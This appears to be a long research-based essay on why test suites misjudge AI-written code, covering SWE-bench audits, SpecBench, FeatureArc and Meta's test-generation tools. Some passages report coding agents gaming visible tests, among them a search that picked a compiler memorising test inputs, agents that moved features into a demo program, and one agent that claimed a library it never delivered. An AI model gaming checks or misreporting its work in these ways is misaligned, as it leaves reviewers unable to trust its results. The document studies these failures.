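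With the larger suite, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had done no better than ChatGPT on the original tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, overtook it with 64.6% and 67.1%. The change in ranking is less certain than the fall in scores, because the two models led ChatGPT by only two and six tasks.

The most useful result for judging coverage comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers shrank the enlarged suite. They kept the original tests and only enough of the new ones to preserve some property of the full suite, such as the branches it covered or the mutants it killed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for GPT-4.

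| Test suite | Average tests per task | GPT-4 programs accepted, of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 145 |
| Same branches covered as HumanEval+ | 11.3 | 141 |
| Same mutants killed as HumanEval+ | 11.4 | 136 |
| Same wrong programs by other models caught as HumanEval+ | 13.8 | 129 |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 125 |

The suite in the second row covers the same branches as HumanEval+ but accepts 16 programs that HumanEval+ rejects. Preserving the mutation score works somewhat better but still accepts 11 wrong programs. Other models' mistakes were the best guide to a new model's mistakes, but using them requires many wrong programs and a reliable way to recognise them.

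### Tests written for one particular fix

HumanEval uses small, standalone functions. SWE-bench, from 2023, instead uses 2,294 issues, which are problems that users and developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue led a human developer to submit a pull request with a fix and usually some tests. The benchmark gives an AI agent the issue and the code from before the fix, and the agent has to produce a patch, a set of edits to that code. The patch is then checked with held-out tests, some of which fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others already pass and should continue to pass.

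Competent people who knew the project wrote these tests, but they wrote them to check one fix. A developer who has just written a fix tests for the mistakes that seem likely in it, and has little reason to test for those that a quite different solution might contain. The tests can also call a new function by the name the developer has just given it, or check other improvements in the same pull request. This is harmless in the project, where the tests and the fix arrive together, but an agent that sees only the issue cannot know the function's name or the other improvements.

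In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks from SWE-bench. It worked with 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one for vague issues and tests that would reject valid solutions. It kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models. Reviewers can spot an unexplained function name by reading a test, but a missing test input is harder to notice because they have to imagine wrong solutions that nobody has written yet.

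### Patches that passed and were wrong

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) automated the search for missing inputs. They had GPT-4o read each issue, the existing tests and the project's code, decide where new tests belonged, and write them. They ran the new tests on both the human fix and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

One of the issues was that the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a library for drawing charts, could not handle missing data. The developer's test had values missing from both x and y. An IBM agent's patch passed this test, but the patched function still stopped with an error when values were missing only from x.

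Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong. That rate applies only to the 26 tasks, because it excludes passing patches for the rest of the benchmark. The method can find a gap in the tests only if an agent has submitted a patch that behaves differently from the human fix, so it misses gaps that no agent's patch has yet exposed.

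The researchers also found a fault in the software that reads SWE-bench's test results from a text log. It misread the log for more than half of the Verified tasks. In one case it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. After the researchers corrected the fault, 79 patches that had counted as passing turned out to fail. A reported pass therefore depends on this software as well as on the tests.

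Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 passing patches that three agents produced for SWE-bench Verified tasks. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed in the pull request, so they first ran the rest of each project's tests. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke behavior that these tests checked.

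Next they used their own tool, PatchDiff, which gives a language model the human fix and the agent's patch and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference in behaviour is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify the correct behaviour where the two versions differed.

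One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. In a certain mode, SymPy reported an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with real ones. The human developer fixed the check. The agent disabled it in that mode, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests confirmed that the error was gone but did not include a point with an imaginary coordinate.

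Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. This counts all the undecidable patches as right. If they were all wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. The uncertainty comes more from the issue descriptions than from the testing, because no further test could determine what a user wanted but didn't write down.

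Other estimates lie in the same range. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of 251 patches from a single agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, with strengthened tests rejecting 19.78% of the passing patches from the 30 leading agents. Yu, Cao and colleagues added tests for code that the existing ones did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches to find mistakes the tests still missed. Under the new tests, the best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place. The rejections are justified only where the new tests require what the issues ask for. Patches like Wang's 51 undecidable ones would fail any test that accepts only the behaviour of the human fix.

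### What the maintainers would have merged

The maintainers of an open-source project run it and decide which pull requests to merge. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five AI models as they would any pull request. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

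METR had already adjusted that estimate for the maintainers' own inconsistency. It included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even then, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on average with the tests than with the maintainers. The gap was much wider when measured by task length. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes. Judged by the maintainers, that falls to about eight minutes.

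Not all of this gap is a failure of the tests. The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Tests could in principle catch the first two, but a program can give the right answer on every input and still be poorly written and hard to maintain. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments, so METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code.

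METR assumed that good patches seldom fail the tests, so it showed the maintainers few failing patches. To check this assumption, METR had them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

### Tests that rejected right answers

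In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified to find out whether slowing progress on the benchmark was due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

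In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests enforced details of one implementation. For example, one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was a request to show type information in a diagram. The human developer's fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that draws the diagram correctly but has no function with that name fails before any test of the diagram runs.

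In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one SymPy pull request resolved three separate issues with the same function. The task description covers only one, but the tests cover all three, so agents often fixed the described issue and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, where one would expect unfair tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Even that minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated for flawed tasks of all kinds. METR's one case in 27 conflicts with this less than it seems to, because an over-specific test rejects a right patch only if somebody submits one, and many of the patches that fail such a test are also wrong.

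The choice of sample also affects which error an audit can find. An audit of problems that a model keeps failing is more likely to find tests that are too specific than tests that are too weak, since a weak test makes a problem easier to pass. Wang and colleagues started from passing patches, so they could find only weak tests. Neither study gives both error rates for the same tasks.

Over-specific tests can also pass a model that has memorized the answer, when a competent programmer working from the description would fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the project concerned, had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce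 the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. It withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decisions, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five software engineers per task independently reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the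 tasks unsolvable.

This second OpenAI audit covered both errors. Its categories include over-strict tests, unclear or misleading instructions, and tests that check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between them, which suggests that missing checks are harder to notice than unreasonable ones, at least for the agents.

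The best models scored 80.3% on these tasks. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks are broken, passes on broken tasks must account for at least 8 to 14 percentage points of that score. Some of those passes may be sound, because a good patch can also satisfy a poor test. Others, which the score counts in the same way, may be incomplete fixes that the tests failed to catch, or lucky or remembered guesses at details that the description left out.

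### The same coverage for good and bad suites

To put numbers on both errors, suppose 100 programmers and AI systems each submit a version of the refund program, which must require a manager's signature for refunds above 500 dollars. Sixty programs are right. The other 40 wrongly refuse an unsigned refund of exactly 500 dollars. The shop also has a correct reference program, which happens to contain a function named `needs_signature`. Fifteen of the right programs and 10 of the wrong ones contain a function with the same name that does the same job for the amounts tested.

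The shop considers four test suites. All the refunds in them are unsigned, and all the expected results are correct. Coverage is measured on the reference program.

| Test suite | Branch coverage | Wrong programs accepted, of 40 | Right programs rejected, of 60 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 dollars | 100% | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 100, 500 and 900 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 100, 500 and 900, plus a call to `needs_signature` | 100% | 0 | 45 | 15% |
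| 100 and 900, plus a call to `needs_signature` | 100% | 10 | 45 | 25% |

The suites all have the same coverage, but only the second passes every right program and fails every wrong one. The 500-dollar test covers no new branch, and the call to a function that the task never required doesn't lower the coverage percentage. The pass rate is useful only to someone who already knows that 60 of the programs are right.

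A mutation score would expose the flaw in the first suite, because the mutant with "below 500" survives it, but not the flaw in the third. The score rises as a suite detects more departures from the reference program, and a suite that requires details specific to that program will detect more of them. A suite can therefore have a high mutation score and still reject most correct programs.

Measuring how often tests pass wrong programs and fail right ones requires programs that have already been judged some other way. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, collected 82,579 patches that coding agents produced for 619 tasks, and used them to evaluate AI-written tests. They score a test suite on whether it reproduces the original issue, accepts the correct patches and rejects the incorrect ones. They point out that a suite can fail on the buggy program and pass on the reference fix,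 as SWE-bench requires, and still accept other patches that are incorrect and reject others that are correct.

A shop manager with one new program has no such collection, but can still ask, in plain language, what each failing test checks and where the request includes that requirement. If the answer is "The function must have the name `needs_signature`", the manager can easily see that nobody asked for it. The missing 500-dollar test is harder to find this way because it produces no failure to ask about.

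## Coding agents that pass the tests they can see

Coding agents in everyday use can usually see the tests their code must pass, unlike AI systems on SWE-bench, which submit patches without seeing the tests used to evaluate them. A developer can give an agent such as Claude Code or Codex a specification and a test suite, and the agent runs the suite, reads the failures and edits the code, repeating until every test passes. The reviewer then receives a report that all tests passed, which a capable agent can nearly always produce even if the program is wrong.

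### How revision changes the meaning of a pass

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong. The tests pass all the right ones and fail 40 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 programs that pass, 10 are wrong, or 17%. The agent then revises the 40 failures until they pass too, and the outcome depends on how it does so:

- If it discards each failed program and writes a fresh one with the same odds, about 17 of the final 100 are wrong.
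- If it always finds and corrects the underlying mistake, 10 are wrong.
- If in half of the cases it repairs only the inputs that the tests try, 30 are wrong.

The reviewer sees 100 perfect test reports each time. The tests are an independent sample of each program's behaviour only until the agent uses the failures to change the program. The shop had to draw new refund requests for the same reason, after using the old ones to repair its program. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

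### Two test suites for every task

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI, measured how much a coding agent's score on visible tests can differ from its score on hidden ones. Each of the 30 tasks requires a complete system. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a reader of the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification, some skeleton code and an average of 59 visible tests per task, each of which checks one feature. The researchers then run an average of 93 hidden tests per task, most of which combine several features. The specification requires the features to work together, and the reference solution passes both suites.

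*gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate*

One task is a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard query language. Suppose a company keeps one table of employees and another of departments. One visible test joins two tables, another groups rows, and a third keeps only the groups that meet a condition. A held-out test might do all of this in one query, which asks for the departments with an average salary above 50,000:

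```
SELECT departments.name, AVG(employees.salary)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING AVG(employees.salary) > 50000
```

Agents often wrote separate code for each operation. In a query that groups employees by department name, for example, the JOIN code correctly matches employees with their departments. But the GROUP BY code handles only the original table's columns, which don't include the department name added by the join, so the query fails. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

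The researchers made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several models. Every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had them.

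The worst gaps were in the larger tasks. Where the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The 90th percentile of the gap, the value that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size (28 in the paper's abstract). But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and its effect is hard to separate from that of the programming language. Seven of the nine smallest tasks are in Python, while all of those from 25,000 lines upwards are in C or Go. The trend justifies caution with large projects, but a reviewer cannot use it to estimate the gap in a particular one.

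Giving the agents more time to search did not reliably help. Gaps between visible and held-out pass rates persisted throughout, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. One search produced a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests, but then selected a program that had memorised the visible test inputs and passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out tests. Even an agent that doesn't game the tests needs a failing test to prompt a revision. In one setting of *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), all 55 programs passed the visible tests at the first attempt, so the model revised none of them, and five then failed hidden tests.

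Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points.

### Gaming the tests or failing to integrate

*SpecBench* calls its measure the "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means achieving a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The paper argues that a genuine solution would pass both suites. That is true of a complete solution, but an agent that tries honestly and cannot make the features work together will also do better on the visible tests, because they are easier. This fits what the researchers found when they inspected the programs. Deliberate exploits were rare, and failures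 like the one in the database were common. They say that the database agent was not deliberately hacking the reward.

The gap is also an odd measure of gaming because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Some of the C compilers with no gap didn't work. A gap can also shrink because the visible score has fallen, so the held-out score is more informative.

An appendix to the paper includes a rough control, another C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it on a different suite, one widely used for real compilers. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had tuned it to the visible tests. Most of the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The paper treats this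 as reward hacking of the other suite, which contains only valid programs, but an accidental omission that the suite failed to catch explains the result equally well.

Other evidence suggests that held-out tests are a poor way to detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at recognising the clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection very little.

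To find out how visible tests affect an agent's work, researchers have to give it the same task with and without the tests. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) did this at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*, using two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a package of code that other programs can reuse. Because a library does nothing on its own, the 222 tests operated the table through a small demonstration program.

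In six runs the agents had no access to the tests, and their libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In another twelve the agents could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The agents used this access in eleven of those runs and scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had put at least one of four functions (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) directly into the demonstration program, and the library's own version was unused or missing. One agent reported that it had implemented the table with sorting, selection and resizing, but it delivered no library.

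The other four runs produced working libraries that passed all 222 tests. The same model scored well below that when it could not see the tests, so visible tests made some of the products much better. Ma and colleagues avoid the term reward hacking because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. With 18 runs on one task, they cannot say how common the problem is. A reviewer who saw only the scores could not have told the four good libraries from the other seven deliveries.

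### Where a coverage report would have helped

Measuring coverage of the library's code would have exposed some of these seven deliveries. If an agent writes a sorting function in the library but the demonstration program sorts the table with its own code, the tests never run the library's function, and a coverage report marks its lines as unexecuted. The researchers ran a similar check, equivalent to testing with a large mutant. They emptied the library's resizing function in one such delivery, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change to a library that the demonstration program did use, 12 of the 29 failed.

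The report has to list the library separately, because a single percentage for the whole project could look good if most of the code is in the demonstration program. If the library is missing, coverage doesn't help, since there are no library lines to mark. A reviewer would notice sooner by asking to see the library used in a second program.

*SpecBench* did not measure coverage, but its database example suggests that coverage could have been high despite the fault. Tests of single features can run every line and branch of the JOIN code and the GROUP BY code without revealing that the program has no code to pass the department name from one to the other. Even a criterion based on data dependencies, which requires tests to follow a value from where the program sets it to where it uses it, would miss this fault because there is no such path to test. The compiler that accepts invalid programs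 has the same kind of fault, since the code for the check is missing. The visible tests would probably cover most of the code that an agent wrote to pass them.

### Self-tests and hidden tests in late 2026

Newer models still submit code that passes their own tests but fails hidden ones. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong gave ten agents 73 software features to build in two to ten stages. At each stage, the agent received the requirements and the exact names and signatures it had to use. It could write and run any tests, but the researchers kept their own tests hidden and never told it whether a stage had failed.

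| Agent's model | Stages that ended with the agent's tests passing | Passed hidden tests of the new feature, after own tests passed | Same, after own tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| All ten agents | 73.8% | 52.7% | 45.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5's work was almost equally likely to be right whether its own final tests passed or failed. Across all agents, the difference was five percentage points when comparing only attempts at the same stage of the same task. One reason is that the agents built on their own undetected mistakes. When the previous stage had failed and the agent's tests still passed, only 24.5% of stages passed the hidden tests.

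Even when the agent's checks touched all the acceptance criteria, only 54.9% of stages passed, compared with 42.1% when they touched only some. A test can address the right requirement and still expect the wrong result, as with the refund of exactly 500 dollars. The hidden tests could also have been unfair, like some of those in SWE-bench, so one of the researchers examined 60 failures in which an agent had checked every criterion and passed its own tests. In 46 of them, the specifications stated or implied what the hidden test expected, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

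The same models look better on a second benchmark. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build whole projects from an empty folder, using a detailed specification that included boundary cases and error conditions. A project counted as solved only if it passed every hidden test. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14, and each project that failed still passed at least 94% of the hidden tests. With different agent software, they solved 12 and 11. Yang and colleagues made one run per task, and they chose the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that the models had very likely been trained on.

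The best agents can therefore often pass tests they have never seen, at least when the specification is thorough and the project is new. This makes a reviewer more likely to receive sound code, but it doesn't make the agent's own report more informative. GPT-6 Astra submitted its two faulty projects as finished, just as it did the 15 sound ones.

### Evidence that the builder neither sees nor writes

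If an agent's own tests provide such weak evidence, the obvious remedy is to have someone else test the program. Sion and April recommend a separate AI verifier that works from the specification, and they describe how to organise its work. A verifier is not independent if the builder can start, configure or stop it, or if its success depends on the program being released.

Before any code is written, a person approves a "Verification Contract", a list of what the finished program must be shown to do. For a document storage service, one entry is that no user's request ever returns another user's document, whether through a list, a search or an export. The shop's contract could include "an unsigned refund of exactly 500 dollars is approved". The contract also lists open questions, such as whether an administrator may read every document. It grows with the number of requirements and risks but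 stays short even if the program is long, so someone who cannot read code could in principle review it.

The verifier first writes tests from the specification, without access to the code, and may not change them later. It then reads the code and adds tests, for instance to kill mutants that the first set missed. If a test fails, the builder learns the input, what the program did and which guarantee it broke, but never sees the test. The final report gives the status of each requirement and lists what remains unverified, and a person decides whether to release the program.

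In the trial with 46 planted faults, the builder's own tests detected 85.1% on average over five runs, and the two-phase verifier detected 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. Some of its gains came from testing a payment rule. To avoid charging a customer twice, the service stores a code for each payment. It must link that code to the customer, because a link to the login session would be lost when the customer logs in again. The builder had programmed this correctly but never tested it. Its tests missed two planted faults of this type in all ten attempts, while the verifier caught them in six. Most of the verifier's detections came from tests it wrote before it saw the code.

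### The price of independence

Computation is a minor obstacle, since the two phases used about 126,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, roughly the length of a novel. False alarms are more serious. The verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, partly because the researchers' software could not run some of them. After the researchers fixed this, the tests still blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs, although only 0.7% of the tests contradicted the reference program. Requiring every test to pass makes such errors matter a great deal. If each of 100 tests has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all correct programs will fail at least one.

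Somebody therefore has to judge each disputed test. Several of the false alarms involved passwords with characters that the computer cannot encode, a case the specification did not mention. A shop manager could decide what should happen in that case if someone explained it, but not if the tool reports only "blocked".

The benefit is harder to estimate than the cost. Every program the builder wrote in the trial was correct, so Sion and April could not measure how often the verifier would stop a wrong one. They also gave the verifiers the specification directly, so they did not test the contract or the final report. They leave the study of how such reports affect people's release decisions to future work.

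Tests written by an independent author can also be weak. When agents wrote tests from specifications in *TestSuiteBench* (2026), most had validity scores of 88% to 96% but mutation scores of only 38% to 56%, so their tests missed 44% to 62% of the deliberate changes to the code. GPT-6 Astra's mutation score was 50.1%. The suites in the trial scored above 95%, but they tested only three small services. On a larger system, a verifier could correctly report that all its tests had passed and still have missed many bugs.

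Hidden tests also become less independent with use, because each counterexample reveals something about them to the builder. In the Microsoft experiment, agents that saw only the tests' names and results, not their code, could still build to them. A reviewer who wants an independent result at the end needs some tests whose results the builder never sees. For the shop, a new random sample of refund requests, checked by somebody who knows the policy, would be enough.

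## Meta's automatic filters for AI-written tests

A language model can write tests much faster than people can check them, so a company that uses one at scale needs software to decide which tests to keep. Sion and April conclude from earlier work that models are most useful for testing when something outside the model measures or rejects what they write. Meta has built three tools that do this. TestGen-LLM keeps tests that reach code that existing tests miss, ACH keeps tests that kill a mutant, and the newest tool looks for tests that fail on a change a programmer is about to make. Meta's staff ran the trials and wrote nearly all the papers, so they were assessing their own tools.

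### Build, pass and add coverage

TestGen-LLM, which Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe, extends the tests that engineers have already written for Meta's Android apps. Engineers group these tests into test classes, usually one for each class of the program. Two language models propose additional tests, and each proposal has to get through three filters:

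1. It must build, which means that it compiles together with the rest of the app.
2. It must pass five times in a row. The repetition removes "flaky" tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although nothing has changed.
3. It must run at least one line of code that no existing test runs.

In a trial on 86 components of Instagram, 75% of the test classes received at least one AI-written test that built, 57% received one that also passed reliably, and 25% received one that also added coverage. The paper's abstract gives these percentages as shares of individual tests, but individual tests succeeded much less often. When engineers used the tool on Instagram and Facebook in late 2023, 1,321 of 32,531 attempts (4%) produced a test that passed all three filters.

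Suppose the refund program still wrongly refuses an unsigned refund of exactly 500 dollars, and the shop's only test is the unsigned refund of 100 dollars. A model proposes four more tests, and the tool compares each one separately with the existing test.

| Proposed test | Expected result | Is the expectation right? | Passes now? | Adds line coverage? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900, unsigned | "refuse" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
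| 900, signed | "approve" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 500, unsigned | "approve" | Yes | No | Not measured | No |
| 500, unsigned | "refuse" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tool discards the only test that exposes the bug and keeps the one that records the bug as correct behaviour. Alshahwan and colleagues accepted this risk knowingly. They write that a failing test may have found a fault but more probably has a wrong expected result, and that the software cannot distinguish the two cases without an oracle. The filters therefore guarantee that a test runs, gives a consistent result and covers code that earlier tests missed, but not that the result it expects is the intended one.

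The filters don't guarantee that a test checks a result. One of the first 17 tests the tool submitted had no assertion, only a note that somebody still had to write it. The test added coverage, so it passed the filters, and a human reviewer rejected it. Another test without an assertion reached reviewers a month later.

Totals of covered lines can also mislead. Those first 17 tests covered 1,460 new lines, more than any of the 36 engineers working alongside the tool, but one test accounted for 1,326 of them. The median test covered 2.5 new lines.

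Engineers had the final say on every test. Over three "test-a-thons", events at which teams set time aside for testing, the tool submitted 339 tests and engineers accepted 196 of them, or 58%. Meta's published acceptance rate of 73% is higher because it leaves out tests that nobody reviewed. Engineers accepted 16 of 17 tests at the first event, 36 of 42 at the second, and 144 of 280 at the third, where they had no preparation. These figures don't measure how many bugs the tests found. Because the tool discards every failing test, it cannot report bugs in the present code, and its tests can catch only bugs that later changes introduce.

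### Mutants that represent a particular worry

The coverage filter discarded the test for a signed 900-dollar refund, even though it was a good test, because it ran only lines that the 100-dollar refund test had already run. Meta's second tool, ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener), would keep the 900-dollar test if it killed a mutant.

Traditional mutation tools change operators and constants by fixed rules, which yields large numbers of mutants with no connection to what a company is worried about. ACH starts from the worry. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used it to guard against privacy violations, in five steps:

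1. A language model receives a description of the concern, the code from an earlier privacy bug, and a class from one of Meta's apps with its tests. It rewrites the class to contain a similar bug.
2. ACH checks that this mutant builds and that all the existing tests still pass, which shows that they would miss such a bug.
3. The model judges whether the mutant really behaves differently from the original.
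4. If so, the model writes tests that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant, and ACH runs them to make sure that they do.
5. An engineer reviews each surviving test, with the mutant as an example of what it can catch.

The shop might worry that the program will start to ignore managers' signatures. The mutant for this fault lacks the manager condition, and the test with the signed $900 refund kills it.

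Foster and colleagues applied ACH to seven of Meta's platforms, with the following results.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes examined | 10,795 |
| Mutants generated | 31,677 |
| Mutants that built and survived the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants left after the screen for equivalence | 4,660 |
| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

The largest drop came at the last step, where ACH found a test for only about 15% of the simulated privacy bugs, even after allowing for equivalent mutants that got past the screen. Meta's existing tests would have missed all of these bugs, so about 85% would still go undetected.

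### Screening out equivalent mutants

Equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original code, are less of a burden for ACH's users than in ordinary mutation testing, because engineers see only mutants that a test has killed. Screening out equivalent mutants mainly saves computing time, but if the model wrongly judges a mutant equivalent, ACH never tries to write a test for it.

To measure the screen's accuracy, Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand and found 137 equivalent ones. Of the mutants the model removed, 79% were equivalent (its precision), but it removed only 47% of the equivalent ones (its recall). Mutants for which the model gave no clear answer count as removed in these figures.

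Many of the misses occurred because the model that was supposed to introduce a bug had only added a comment, as it did in 93 of the 381 mutants. One comment described a bug caused by not checking whether a user was inactive, but the code was unchanged. Such comments could easily mislead the model that judged equivalence, since it read them along with the code. Removing the comments and discarding mutants identical to the original raised precision to 95% and recall to 96%. Foster and colleagues attribute these high figures to the mutants, most of which were either obviously different from the original or obviously equivalent to it, and do not claim that the model is good at judging equivalence in general.

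### The tests that a coverage filter would have discarded

Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage. TestGen-LLM's third filter would have discarded all 277, although each caught a simulated bug that no existing test caught. Some of them may have covered new branches, but Meta could not measure branch coverage at this scale.

Foster and colleagues also compared the two tools directly. TestGen-LLM produced tests for 32% of the classes and ACH for only 5%, but ACH's tests killed 15% of the mutants, compared with 2.4% for TestGen-LLM's. The mutant comparison favours ACH, which kept its tests because they killed these mutants. The 49% figure does not have that problem, but it also concerns simulated bugs. Among AI-written suites from a single model, mutation scores were only weakly related to the detection of real bugs.

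In December 2024, engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, again 73%. They also rated 175 for relevance to privacy, the purpose of the exercise. They considered 36% definitely or possibly relevant and 37% definitely irrelevant, so they must have accepted many tests that had little to do with privacy. The main reasons they gave in their comments for accepting a test were that it covered nontrivial new code or tried an awkward case such as a special value.

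Coverage had again become a reason to approve tests. After an earlier trial of 30 tests, engineers asked Meta to show any added coverage in each test's summary, and Meta did so for the December reviews. Acceptance rates may therefore partly reflect how reviewers respond to coverage figures.

Acceptance also depends on who reviews the tests. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests, while WhatsApp's engineers accepted 50 of 91, even though they rated their tests slightly more relevant. Foster and colleagues suspect that a difference in team culture explains the gap.

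Like TestGen-LLM, ACH keeps only tests that pass on the current code, so the tests it keeps can't reveal existing bugs. Its prompt describes the original class as "correct". If an app already shows a user's location to strangers, a test that forbids this will fail on the original class, and ACH will discard it.

### Tests that are meant to fail

In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call this limitation the "Regression Only Trap". They contrast regression tests, which they call hardening tests, with catching tests, which fail on the code under review.

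Harman and colleagues illustrate the danger of hardening tests with an example about a product database. A new product should start with an empty list of suppliers, and a test checks this with the Python expression `not locs`, which is true for an empty list but also when there is no list at all. If the program wrongly supplies no list, the test still passes, and they warn of a "false sense of security". They propose asking an engineer whether the test should pass, which they expect to take seconds. That should work for a 500-dollar refund with the wrong answer written beside it, but it is less certain to work for `not locs`, which looks right to anyone who doesn't think of the missing list.

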